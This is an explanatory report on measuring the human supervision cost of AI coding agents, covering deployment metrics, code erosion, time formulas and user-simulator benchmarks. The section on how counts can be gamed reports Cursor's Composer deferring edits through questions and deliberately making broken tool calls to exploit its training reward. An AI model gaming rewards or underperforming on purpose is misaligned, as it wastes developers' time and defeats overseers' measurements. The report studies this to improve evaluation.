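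DORA's measure is much narrower than rework in the ordinary sense. It would exclude both the 26 minutes spent repairing a patch before merging it and a planned cleanup of bad code.

DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025 for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Higher AI adoption was associated with higher throughput, meaning that teams delivered more changes or delivered them faster, and with higher instability, which combines the two failure measures. In the previous year's survey, AI adoption was also associated with higher instability, but with lower throughput. DORA now features a newer report, but it is a guide to calculating the return on AI, so the 2025 survey remains DORA's main evidence on instability.

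DORA's survey supports a weaker claim than its statement that AI adoption "increases" instability. According to the passage quoted by the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025), the estimate compares what two people would report if they had the same traits, environment and processes but different levels of AI adoption. A team with badly tangled software might have more failed deployments and also use AI more often. The analysis can correct for that only as far as the survey measured how tangled the software was.

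The relationship may also have changed since then. Confident Commit reports that builds of the main version now succeed more often, after a five-year low, and that developers repair broken ones sooner. Code that builds successfully can still fail in production, but these improvements suggest that teams are adapting.

### What a team's figures say about one agent

Most low-grade misbehavior never affects DORA's measures. Suppose Agent A's default postal code had reached production. If the team that owns `settings.py` noticed it a month later and removed it in a scheduled release, neither rate would change. If the default ended up on shipping labels and forced an urgent fix, the original deployment would count as failed and the fix would count as rework.

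Deployment figures such as change fail rate would not identify the agent responsible for a failure, because a deployment often contains changes by several people and agents, and a failure may come from the way two harmless changes interact. Rates also don't show the number of failures. A team that goes from 100 deployments a month to 200 and keeps its change fail rate at 5 percent has ten failures a month to deal with instead of five.

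A team could compare two agents by assigning changes to them at random and deploying each change separately. Distinguishing a 5 percent failure rate from a 6 percent one by the usual statistical standards would take about 8,000 deployments per agent. At a total of ten deployments per working day, that would take more than six years, by which time both agents would be obsolete. Distinguishing 5 percent from 10 percent would take only about 430 deployments per agent, or four months.

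Comparing teams that use different agents would be faster but misleading. Harvey advises applying the measures to one application or service at a time, because a mobile app and a mainframe system fail for different reasons. He also warns against turning the measures into targets. A team under pressure to lower its change fail rate could do so by releasing trivial changes one by one, which adds successful deployments to the denominator.

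The measures are more useful for following one service over time. *DORA metrics*, a recommendation from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, treats a worsening rework rate as an early warning of unchecked AI-assisted development. A team whose rate climbs after adopting an agent has good reason to look at the incidents behind the increase, which may show what the agent did.

### Security warnings in committed code

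Some defects cause no incident for months or years. Baumann and colleagues looked for these in SWE-chat with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with security weaknesses. They ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted the warnings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit had changed. The last column shows the warnings that appeared minus those that disappeared.

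| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Fixed warnings | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, at least 99% (vibe coding) | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Agent and human | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Human only | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Vibe-coded work added one new warning for every 2,100 lines, compared with one for every 8,300 lines that people wrote themselves. Collaborative commits did about as well as human ones once fixes are included, so the problem seems to lie more in code that nobody reworked than in agent-written code as such.

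Baumann and colleagues compare raw warning rates, but the groups differ in other ways besides who wrote the code. Two of Semgrep's rules produced 46 percent of the new warnings. The more common rule, which produced 33 percent, flags GitHub automation files that refer to outside code by a version label, because the label's owner can later point it at different code. People write many such files when they set up a project. If people vibe-code new projects more often than old ones, vibe-coded work will have a higher warning rate even if the agent is as careful as a person.

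The size of the commits may matter even more. The rate across all commits was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If the researchers calculated it over all lines together, vibe coding contributed at most about 6 percent of the lines, despite making up 41 percent of the sessions, and the human-only commits contained far more. Very large commits often consist of imported or generated files, which would lower the warning rate even if nobody wrote safer code.

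The fourfold difference in warnings is a good reason to scan vibe-coded changes before releasing them. It does not show that an agent makes four times as many security mistakes as a person doing the same task, partly because a warning is not a proven vulnerability.

### Extending the agent's own code

Code that works today can still make later changes harder. Ordinary benchmarks cannot measure this because they discard the agent's code after grading it. SlopCodeBench, by Orlanski and colleagues, has agents extend their own programs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight successive specifications, called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints in all. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then receives the next specification with its earlier code but without the earlier conversation.

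In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, and the agent never sees the tests. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start will have a lot to rewrite later.

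The researchers measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so each additional `if` or loop raises it. Erosion is the mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

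Suppose a program has five functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Each has a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, and erosion is zero. The agent then puts every new feature into one of them, until that function has 100 lines and a complexity of 20. Its mass is now 20 × √100 = 200, the other four add up to 64, and erosion is 200 / 264, or 76 percent.

Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77 percent of the runs and verbosity rose during 75.5 percent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It wrote a near-identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never wrote a shared helper function.

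Some test results barely showed this decay. Between the first and last checkpoints, the pass rate on functionality tests, which check the new behavior most thoroughly, fell only from 62.7 to 57.7 percent. But the pass rate on core tests, which cover behavior that the specification states or shows outright, fell from 64.6 to 35.5 percent. No model solved any problem from beginning to end. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8 percent of the checkpoints.

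For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in these projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while average verbosity was 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. Hobby projects had about the same erosion as famous ones. They also report that erosion grew five times as fast per checkpoint as per human commit in their sample. That ratio is less informative, because a checkpoint adds a whole set of features and a commit may change only three lines.

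It is much less clear whether the decay made later work more expensive. The average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold from first to last, but the programs were also growing. Erosion correlated only weakly with the cost of the next checkpoint (0.17) and almost not at all with its pass rate (−0.02). The number of lines was a much better predictor of cost (0.50). The experiment tested only agents, and a person may well find a 240-line function harder to work with than an agent does.

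Calling all of this misbehavior would also be unfair, because the standard prompt told the agents they only needed to produce a program that satisfied the specification. The researchers therefore tried a second prompt that listed kinds of verbose and overcomplicated code to avoid.

| Model | Checkpoints fully passed, standard → second prompt | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% → 11.2% | 0.64 → 0.42 | $0.66 → $0.73 |
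| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% → 9.2% | 0.51 → 0.28 | $0.72 → $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% → 9.2% | 0.49 → 0.21 | $1.51 → $1.68 |

The agents wrote much cleaner code when instructed to, but each checkpoint cost 7 to 18 cents more. With those instructions, GPT-5.5 fully passed 18 checkpoints, down from 29 with the standard prompt. Part of that drop could be luck, because the standard-prompt results come from each model's best run. The instructions mainly improved the first version of each program. The code still got worse as the agents extended it, except with GPT-5.4.

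## Adding small costs together

Corrections, reviews and failed attempts all take up a person's time, so an evaluator can measure each in minutes and add them together. Ranking agents by this total can reverse their order by task-completion score.

### Expected minutes per task

The simplest version of the sum has three parts:

expected minutes = *F* + *km* + (1 − *p*)*h*

*F* is the fixed time for writing the request and reviewing the result. *k* is the average number of corrections per task, including failed tasks, and *m* is the average minutes per correction, including any resumption time. *p* is the share of tasks that succeed, and *h* is the time a person needs to do a task by hand.

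The numbers in this example are invented. The fixed time is 8 minutes, a correction takes 6, and doing a task by hand takes 60. Agent A succeeds 80 percent of the time and needs four corrections per task. Agent B succeeds 76 percent of the time and needs one.

| | Fixed | Corrections | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 8 | 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.20 × 60 = 12 | 44 minutes |
| Agent B | 8 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 0.24 × 60 = 14.4 | 28.4 minutes |

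Agent A would win on a leaderboard. Over 100 tasks, its four extra successes save 240 minutes of manual work, but its 300 extra corrections take 1,800 minutes.

The two agents' totals are equal when 8 + 4*m* + 12 = 8 + *m* + 14.4, which gives *m* = 0.8. Agent B is the better choice if a correction takes more than 48 seconds. An evaluator can use this result without knowing exactly how long a correction takes, because 48 seconds is hardly enough to read what the agent did and type a reply. If corrections take six minutes, Agent A is the better choice only on tasks that would take more than seven and a half hours by hand.

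OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula without the middle term. It tested models on professional tasks from 44 occupations and estimated the time per task as the model's running time, plus the time an expert needs to review the result, plus the chance of an unsatisfactory result multiplied by the time to do the task by hand. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a result. GPT-5's work beat the expert's 39 percent of the time, so by this estimate, trying GPT-5 first made the expert only 1.12 times as fast.

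That figure assumes that the expert redoes every rejected draft from scratch. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that the speedup would be 3.56 if rejected drafts took no time to fix, so the true value could be anywhere between the two figures. The three-part formula has the same weakness, since a failed attempt may leave some usable work. It also treats a success as finished work, although METR estimated that patches that passed their tests still needed 26 minutes of repair.

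### Where simple addition fails

The formula is arithmetically correct because averages can be added even if the underlying events are related. But the averages are hard to estimate, and one agent's mistakes can change several of them at once.

Long tails make an average hard to estimate. Suppose 95 of 100 corrections take two minutes each and the other five take 82 minutes each. The mean is six minutes and the median is two. Only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of corrections. With the median, Agent A's total would be 28 minutes and Agent B's 24.4, which hides most of the difference. But a test with only 20 corrections has a 36 percent chance of including none of the long ones, in which case its mean would also be two minutes.

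The choice of average also matters in real data. Lijo reanalyzed 246 tasks from METR's randomized trial of AI tools and found that the tools made developers 19 percent slower by the geometric mean, which reflects the typical task, and 24 percent slower by total hours. Total hours are the right measure for adding up costs.

Misbehavior also recurs. Tang and colleagues looked at consecutive sessions in the same repository and found that the probability of an episode was 0.519 if the previous session had at least one, and 0.336 if it had none.

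If each session depended only on the one before it, 100 consecutive sessions would provide about as much information about an agent's rate of bad sessions as 69 independent ones. And if bad sessions actually caused later ones, preventing one would prevent another 0.22 on average, saving about a fifth more time than that session alone would have lost.

The causal part is probably smaller, because some repositories are harder for agents than others. Malformed commands recurred most strongly, at about four times the rate expected by chance. An agent that uses the wrong command syntax for a developer's computer will probably do so again in the next session, whether or not anything went wrong in the last one.

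Developers can sometimes stop the repetition by updating files and other resources that guide the agent in later sessions, as some did in *The Work Behind Delegation*. If writing down a rule takes ten minutes and prevents a six-minute correction in each of the next five sessions, it saves 20 minutes overall. A test that starts each task afresh would count the ten minutes but not the time saved later.

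When a person loses trust in an agent, even tasks where it made no mistake can take longer, because the fixed time *F* increases. In Lijo's model, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate the person expects. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, a person who comes to expect twice as many errors should check for another 3.5 minutes per task. That would raise Agent A's total from 44 to 47.5 minutes.

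People differ so much that a comparison of two agents can easily reflect differences between their users instead. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. They sorted the engineers' weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th. The heaviest users were largely the same people throughout. When an engineer's token use doubled, their commits rose by only about 10 percent.

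The study measured tokens rather than minutes of work, but supervision time may well vary between people too. Having the same people use both agents, in random order, would be safer than comparing separate groups.

The amount of detail in a request also affects the cost of a run. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and found that replacing a full specification with a plain description of the problem increased token use by 29.7 percent. A user who writes detailed requests may therefore pay less for the run but spend longer writing.

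Even a perfectly measured average may be wrong for a particular developer. A developer who can correct an agent in 30 seconds would spend 22 minutes per task with Agent A and 22.9 with Agent B, so they should choose Agent A.

### Rare severe events

Averaging would make a deleted database look like a small inconvenience. The 11 hard-to-reverse episodes that Tang and colleagues found amount to about one per 1,870 sessions. Suppose people lost 40 hours of work to each one. The average loss would be 1.3 minutes per session. An agent that caused twice as many of these episodes but saved two minutes of checking per session would have a better average.

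The average would also depend mostly on luck. At that rate, a test with 300 tasks has an 85 percent chance of containing no severe event. If it contains one, the 40 hours add eight minutes to the average task. Agent B's total would be 28.4 minutes without the event and 36.4 minutes with it.

Some of the harm also falls on people whose time the formula does not count, such as customers who lose their data. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time and cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional and judged about 3 percent catastrophic, a category that included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

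Evaluators should therefore report severe events next to the total, describe each one, and state the number of tasks tested. If there were none in 300 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Evaluators would need about 5,600 tasks without a severe event to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,870 tasks.

### Several measures or one

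Researchers who study developer productivity have long warned against reducing it to a single number. SPACE, a framework from 2021, takes its name from five dimensions:

- Satisfaction and well-being, such as whether developers are happy with their tools or close to burnout.
- Performance, meaning the outcome of the work, such as reliability or customer satisfaction.
- Activity, such as the number of commits or code reviews.
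- Communication and collaboration, such as the quality of reviews and how easily people can find documentation.
- Efficiency and flow, such as how often people can work without delays or interruptions.

SPACE recommends choosing measures from at least three of its dimensions, including at least one based on what developers report. Its main argument is that the same number can have opposite causes. Commits may increase because the tools have improved, or because people are working long hours to make up for bad ones. During the pandemic, some activity measures rose while some developers were approaching burnout.

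"The SPACE of Developer Productivity" also argues that measures change behavior. A team judged only on the amount of work it completes has little reason to help other teams or train new colleagues. SPACE therefore combines measures that can conflict, so that a gain on one at the expense of another shows.

DevEx, short for developer experience, puts more weight on how the work feels to the person doing it. *An Actionable Framework for Understanding and Improving Developer Experience* (Greiler, Storey and Noda, 2022) presents an early version of this approach, based on interviews with 21 developers. It defines developer experience as how developers think about, feel about and value their work, and concludes that how much each factor matters depends on the person and the situation, including seniority.

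Later work on DevEx concentrates on flow state (deep concentration), feedback loops (such as how quickly developers get answers and code reviews), and cognitive load (the mental effort that the code and tools demand). *DevEx in Action*, by Forsgren, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, surveyed developers to measure the effects of these factors. According to Microsoft's *Quantifying the impact of developer experience*, developers with plenty of time for deep work felt 50 percent more productive than those without it. Those who understood their code well felt 42 percent more productive than those who understood little or none of it. These are survey answers, so they cannot prove that the working conditions caused the differences.

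Supervising an agent affects all three factors, and a total in minutes only partly captures them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers about coding agents. Half of them both said agents reduced their workload and rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. An agent can evidently save someone time and still make the remaining work more tiring.

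Agarwal and colleagues describe what can happen when one convenient number becomes a target. An employee at Meta built a dashboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and Salesforce set minimum monthly spending targets. There are also anecdotal reports of employees inflating their token use.

These arguments are strong against ranking people or teams by a single number, but weaker when someone has to choose between two agents, because choosing requires weighing one measure against another. A buyer who prefers Agent B has decided that three fewer corrections matter more than four percentage points of success. A formula lets other people see that judgment and change it if their own corrections take less time. The formula is unnecessary if one agent is better on every measure.

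*ACEM* (El-Ramly, 2026) proposes a model that adds the costs of tokens, infrastructure and human work in money. The human cost is the number of reviews times their length, plus the share of rejected outputs times the hours needed to rework each one, all multiplied by the reviewer's hourly cost. El-Ramly has not yet tested the model on real projects and leaves each organization to set its constants.

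Lijo argues for keeping minutes and money separate, because the value of a minute depends on whose it is. If Agent B cost $2 more in tokens per task, the 15.6 minutes it saves would be worthwhile for anyone whose time costs more than $7.69 an hour. This threshold is more useful to readers than a total based on somebody else's salary.

Lijo treats undetected errors the same way, by calculating how much time each one would have to take up later to cancel out the time saved. Suppose Agent B let three more errors per 100 tasks slip past the developer than Agent A did. Agent B would still be the better choice if each error took less than 15.6 / 0.03 = 520 minutes to deal with later. A team working on an internal prototype and a team working on a payment system could both use this number and reach opposite decisions.

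The best approach is probably to publish the separate measures along with the total and its break-even points. The total helps people choose, and the separate measures help them notice when an agent has improved one part of the sum by making something else worse.

### How each count can be gamed

If companies train or advertise agents on these counts, the counts can improve while the agents become more troublesome to use.

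An agent can ask fewer questions by guessing. Suppose it asks 20 questions over 100 tasks, and each takes the developer one minute to answer. If it guesses instead, half its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess wastes ten minutes of the developer's time, the developer saves 20 minutes but loses 100.

The opposite has happened in practice. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, trains its model Composer partly on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. In another case, the training process discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer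 learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Evaluators who count an agent's questions therefore also need to count its wrong guesses, and those who count wrong edits also need to count the tasks on which the agent made no edit.

An agent can reduce the number of turns by doing more before it reports back, but this can increase rework. Suppose a task has four steps, and at each one the agent has a 10 percent chance of making a wrong assumption that spoils all the later steps. If the developer checks after every step, the task takes four turns and an average of 0.4 steps need redoing. If the agent completes all four steps in one turn, the average rises to about 0.9.

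The developer also has a larger change to review at the end, and may not read all of it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that developers rarely watched their agents work, and suggests this may have been because they delegated small tasks, for which checking the final result was often enough. That check would no longer be enough if agents made larger changes to save turns. Evaluators should therefore report the size of each change and the errors found in a later audit, as well as the number of turns.

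An agent can reduce review time by sounding reliable. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked financial briefs written by another model. Each brief contained nine figures, and 30 percent had an error. When the reviewer was told the true error rate, no errors got through. When told the rate was 3 percent, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs reached the client with an error. Based on the times given in the reviewer's instructions, this saved about 21 minutes of checking and caused 135 minutes of later work per brief.

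People may not react as strongly as this reviewer, which followed costs written into its prompt. But a confident closing message could also lead a developer to spend less time on review, and that would improve the agent's total unless somebody looked for the errors the developer missed.

The number of corrections also falls when users give up. Suppose Agent A's users give up after one correction, and its success rate falls from 80 to 30 percent as a result. The expected time becomes 8 + 6 + 0.70 × 60 = 56 minutes. The estimate reflects the problem because the abandoned tasks count as failures. If the records include only tasks that ended in a commit, as SWE-chat's normally do, the same agent seems to take 8 + 6 = 14 minutes.

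Users who fix the code themselves without complaining cause a similar error. In Cursor's own test, an improved Composer received 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Some of that drop could have come from users who no longer bothered to complain, but the agent's edits also stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, which makes a real improvement more likely.

### The missing human baseline

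Users often push back against coding agents, but human developers also misread requests, forget instructions and say that something works when it doesn't. None of the studies of agent sessions discussed here measured how often human colleagues correct each other, so it is hard to say whether users push back against agents unusually often.

The formula has the same gap, because it includes no errors or review time for work done by hand. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their own calculation also leaves out the time to review a human professional's work and the possibility that the work is unsatisfactory.

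Suppose a task done by hand also needs ten minutes of a colleague's review and ten minutes of fixes, and so takes 80 minutes instead of 60. Agent A's total rises to 48 minutes and Agent B's to 33.2. The gap between them hardly changes, but Agent B now saves 46.8 minutes over working by hand, instead of 31.6. The baseline therefore matters much more for deciding whether to use an agent than for choosing which one.

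The closest evidence comes from METR's review of SWE-bench patches, in which maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches that their projects had already merged. A direct comparison of people and agents could count the corrections in review comments on their code changes, using the same definition of a correction for both. It would still miss issues that colleagues resolve in conversation before submitting the code.

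## Tests that measure how much steering an agent needs

To find out whether another agent would have needed fewer corrections than the one in a recorded session, an evaluator has to give several agents the same job and user. A person could play that user properly only once, because after the first session they know what tends to go wrong. Several benchmarks from 2026 therefore use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user.

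### Why recorded messages don't fit a new agent

Sending each new agent the recorded messages would be simpler, but the messages may not fit what that agent has done. Suppose an evaluator sends Agent B the developer's four messages from Agent A's session. Agent B fixes the export in its first turn. It is then told to restore `settings.py`, which it never touched, and shown the output of two tests that failed on Agent A's code but pass on its own. At best it wastes two turns establishing that nothing is wrong, and at worst it breaks a correct fix. If an agent made a new mistake, such as deleting a test, none of the messages would mention it. Every agent would also receive exactly four messages, so the count couldn't show which agents needed more steering.

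A simulator bases each message on what the new agent has done so far. It has to stay close enough to the recorded user that every agent gets the same job, while still responding to events the recorded user never saw.

### SWE-Together

For SWE-Together, published in June 2026, Wu and colleagues started with 11,260 public sessions, about half of them from SWE-chat. Fixed rules removed sessions without several user messages, real code edits or an identifiable public project, and sessions in which the user wrote most of the final change. A language model then rejected work that depended on something outside the project, such as a live service or a private password. For each remaining session, an agent restored the project to its starting state, wrote tests and drafted instructions for the simulator. In the end, 109 sessions, about 1 percent, became tasks. The selection favors clear goals and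 checkable results, so it probably leaves out much of the vague, exploratory work in which users steer the most.

The simulator's instructions contain the recorded user's later messages and the circumstances where each applies. After every agent turn, the simulator receives a summary of what the agent did and chooses one of five actions: stay silent (the default), ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or have the agent check something external.

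A language model grades the final code against a weighted list of goals that it wrote before seeing any agent's work. A run counts as solved if it earns at least 85 percent of the weight. The code from the original sessions reaches that threshold in only 78 percent of the 93 tasks where the researchers could extract it, partly because code alone can't meet the goals that concern conduct, such as explaining a change to the user.

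The measure of steering is

User Correction = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

Unlike a correction, a nudge questions the agent's work without saying that something is wrong. Agent A's developer sent three corrections, so the agent would score 3. If she had replaced one with "are you sure the tests ran?", the score would have been 2.2. Wu and colleagues chose the lower weight because a nudge puts less pressure on the agent. They did not measure whether a nudge takes a fifth as much of the user's time as a correction, and the user may well do just as much checking before asking a skeptical question.

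Seven models attempted every task twice in the same harness.

| Model | Runs solved | User Correction | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 | 23.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 | 24.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 | 21.0 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 | 36.2 |

### What User Correction adds to the pass rate

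Pass rate and User Correction have a correlation of −0.92, so pass rate accounts for about 85 percent of the variation in User Correction across these models. Much of this comes from the models at the extremes. Without MiniMax-2.7, the correlation weakens to −0.81. Among the four models from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.1, those with higher pass rates needed slightly more correction, but the four differ by only 0.06, which could easily be chance.

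Complaints from the simulator and failed runs are correlated partly because of how the test is built. A defect that the agent leaves in the code gives the simulator a reason to complain, and the same defect may cause the run to fail. Comparing two models only on tasks that both solved would distinguish tiresome agents from weak ones better than the overall average does.

User Correction does show how large the differences are. If each correction takes six minutes and each failed task takes an hour, as in the earlier comparison of Agents A and B, MiniMax-2.7 would take about 18.5 minutes more of a person's time per task than Claude Opus 4.8, with 4.7 of those minutes going to corrections and 13.8 to failures. A buyer who looked only at the pass rate would still choose the right model but would miss about a quarter of the difference. Agents A and B, which were invented, needed one correction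 and four, a much larger gap than between any pair in the table.

That may be because real models are more alike than the invented ones, or because the simulator lets too many mistakes pass. It can't stop an agent mid-turn, edit a file or look at a screen. It also gives little feedback on mistakes that the recorded agent never made.

The evidence conflicts on how realistic SWE-Together's simulated user is. Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and the annotators mistook the simulated one for the real one in 46 percent of 312 judgments, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. But when Kim and colleagues gave a language model a similar choice, it told the two apart almost every time. They also found that the simulator was passive in 96.1 percent of replays, meaning that at least once it let the agent continue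 where the real user had stepped in, or kept going after the real user had stopped. Kim and colleagues were testing their own competing simulator, and they ran SWE-Together's on a model they had chosen. Still, if the simulator often stays silent, User Correction is too low, probably most of all for agents that make unusual mistakes.

### SWE-WhatIf

SWE-WhatIf, the competing simulator, replaces the list of messages with a description of the user's intents. An intent is an outcome or piece of information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for what satisfies it and conditions that lead the user to raise or drop it.

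In one recorded session, a user wanted a command to print its help text when someone left out a required flag. The model of this user has four intents: the help text, a new branch for the change, a review of the change, and a short hint explaining why the help text appears. The simulated user asks for the hint only if a review suggests it, because that is when the recorded user asked for it. This happened in one replay but not in another, where the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint.

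After each turn, a language model judges which criteria and conditions the agent has met. A program updates the state of each intent, and a language model writes the next message in the recorded user's style. If four turns pass without progress on an intent, the simulated user gives up on it.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 89 sessions. When they compared single replies with those of the real users, SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity and SWE-Together scored 51.3. After they paraphrased the sessions and merged some messages, the two were about equal. A score near 50 means the replies were only moderately similar.

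In the more informative test, the researchers listed the actions that each recorded user had objected to, then ran the session with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat those actions and the other told to avoid them. A good simulator should produce a better result for the careful agent. With SWE-WhatIf, the careful agent won 52 tasks, lost 23 and tied the rest. With the three other simulators, including SWE-Together's, its win rate was between 50.6 and 55.6 percent, which is not reliably better than chance.

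SWE-WhatIf is therefore the only one of the four with good evidence that it detects conduct at all. But the careless agent had instructions to misbehave, and it still did at least as well as the other agent in 37 of the 89 tasks. Two ordinary agents differ less in conduct, so they would probably be harder to tell apart. In about half of its replays, the simulator also made demands that the real user never made, such as another round of checks, which added messages unrelated to the agent's mistakes.

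### Five models and different kinds of users

Kim and colleagues combine success and steering in one score, which they call burden-adjusted success:

success × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

Success is the share of goals met, and the message counts leave out the opening request. An agent's success score stays the same if it needs as many messages as the recorded agent. The researchers ran five models once each on 58 tasks. They also ranked the models separately by whether the user had any reactive intents and by how detailed the opening request was. The user raises a reactive intent only if something happens during the work, such as a failing test.

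| Model | Goals met | Messages | Adjusted score | Rank without / with reactive intents | Rank for detailed / brief requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.3% | 6.4 | 81.6 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65.1% | 6.7 | 78.0 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 2 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 6.3 | 77.2 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 57.9% | 6.2 | 71.7 | 3 / 3 | 2 / 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 7.1 | 66.2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |

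GPT-6 Sol did best for users who gave details at the start, and the Claude models did best for users who began with a short request. If this pattern is real, it is more useful to a buyer than the overall ranking. But each task was run only once, and each group had only 23 to 35 tasks, so some of the changes in rank are probably noise.

The researchers checked their ranking of five models against Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' sessions. The two agree on the order of nine of the ten pairs of models, while SWE-Together's leaderboard agrees with Agent Arena on eight. Ranking the models by the share of goals met, without adjusting for messages, would have matched Agent Arena on all ten. A gap of less than a percentage point decides the tenth pair, and five models are too few for firm conclusions, but the comparison doesn't support the adjustment itself.

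Replays may be more useful to individuals. Sixteen people provided their own sessions and read replays of them with three anonymous agents. Afterward, 14 ranked the agents differently than they had predicted, and 12 said that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. They marked 49 percent of the simulated replies as sounding like them and 13 percent as not. A few complained that their simulated selves kept insisting on something they themselves would have let go.

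### A flaw in the combined score

Suppose the recorded user sent four messages after the opening request. One new agent meets 80 percent of the goals after a single message, and another meets all of them after four.

| | Success | Simulated messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 × 5/2 = 2.0 |
| Finishes | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 × 5/5 = 1.0 |

The agent that left a fifth of the goals unmet scores twice as high. At six minutes per message, it saves the user 18 minutes, so it might be the better choice if the user can finish the missing fifth by hand in 12 minutes. But its score would be the same if the missing fifth took two days. The formula would also give an agent that met 40 percent of the goals after one message the same score as the one that met them all after four.

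Such cases are less common than the formula allows, because the simulated user normally continues until it has satisfied or given up on every intent. The score can still be distorted in smaller ways. On tasks with a brief opening request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both needed 5.4 messages on average, and Sonnet met 4.1 percentage points more goals, but its adjusted score was 11.5 points higher. This is probably because a short replay of a long session multiplies the score several times, so a few such tasks can have a large effect on the average.

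The formula also counts every message equally. In the help text example, the agent whose review suggested a hint received an extra message asking for it, so its more useful review lowered its score. User Correction avoids this by not counting new requirements. Adding up minutes, with a separate term for unfinished work, would avoid both problems.

### Three tests of other skills

In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user starts with a vague request and reveals the rest a little at a time. The paper takes 75 fully specified tasks from three existing benchmarks and gives each specification to a simulator modeled on the terse "expert nitpickers" of SWE-chat. The simulator can search the agent's files, so it can object to something the agent didn't mention. The original benchmarks' tests and grading criteria still determine whether the final code is correct.

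With the full specification at the start, GPT-5.5 solved 48.0 percent of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7 percent. With the simulated user, those rates fell to 24.7 and 26.7 percent. GPT-5.5's cost per attempt rose from $2.78 to $9.84, and its cost per solved task from about $6 to about $40. Forgotten requirements made up roughly a third of the failure labels, and technical bugs another third. In about 12 percent of the labels, the simulated user had never passed on the requirement, so the agent did not cause those failures.

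SWE-Interact measures how much less successful an agent is when the user explains the job gradually. Its message count is a poor measure of the burden on the user, because the simulator reveals requirements one at a time no matter how good the agent is.

UserSWE puts a price on each turn. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, run the tests after every turn of a debugging conversation, for 72 tasks. If all tests pass after *k* turns out of a maximum of *K*, the agent scores

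(*K* + 1 − *k*) / *K*

and otherwise it scores zero. With a maximum of five turns, a fix in the first turn earns 1, a fix in the third earns 0.6 and a fix in the fifth earns 0.2.

Which agent does best depends on how many turns the user is willing to take. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks in one turn, 31.9 percent, which was 14 tasks more than GPT-6 Astra at 12.5 percent. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra led with 81.9 percent, only four tasks ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 76.4 percent. Claude Opus 5 led at most points in between and had the best average score.

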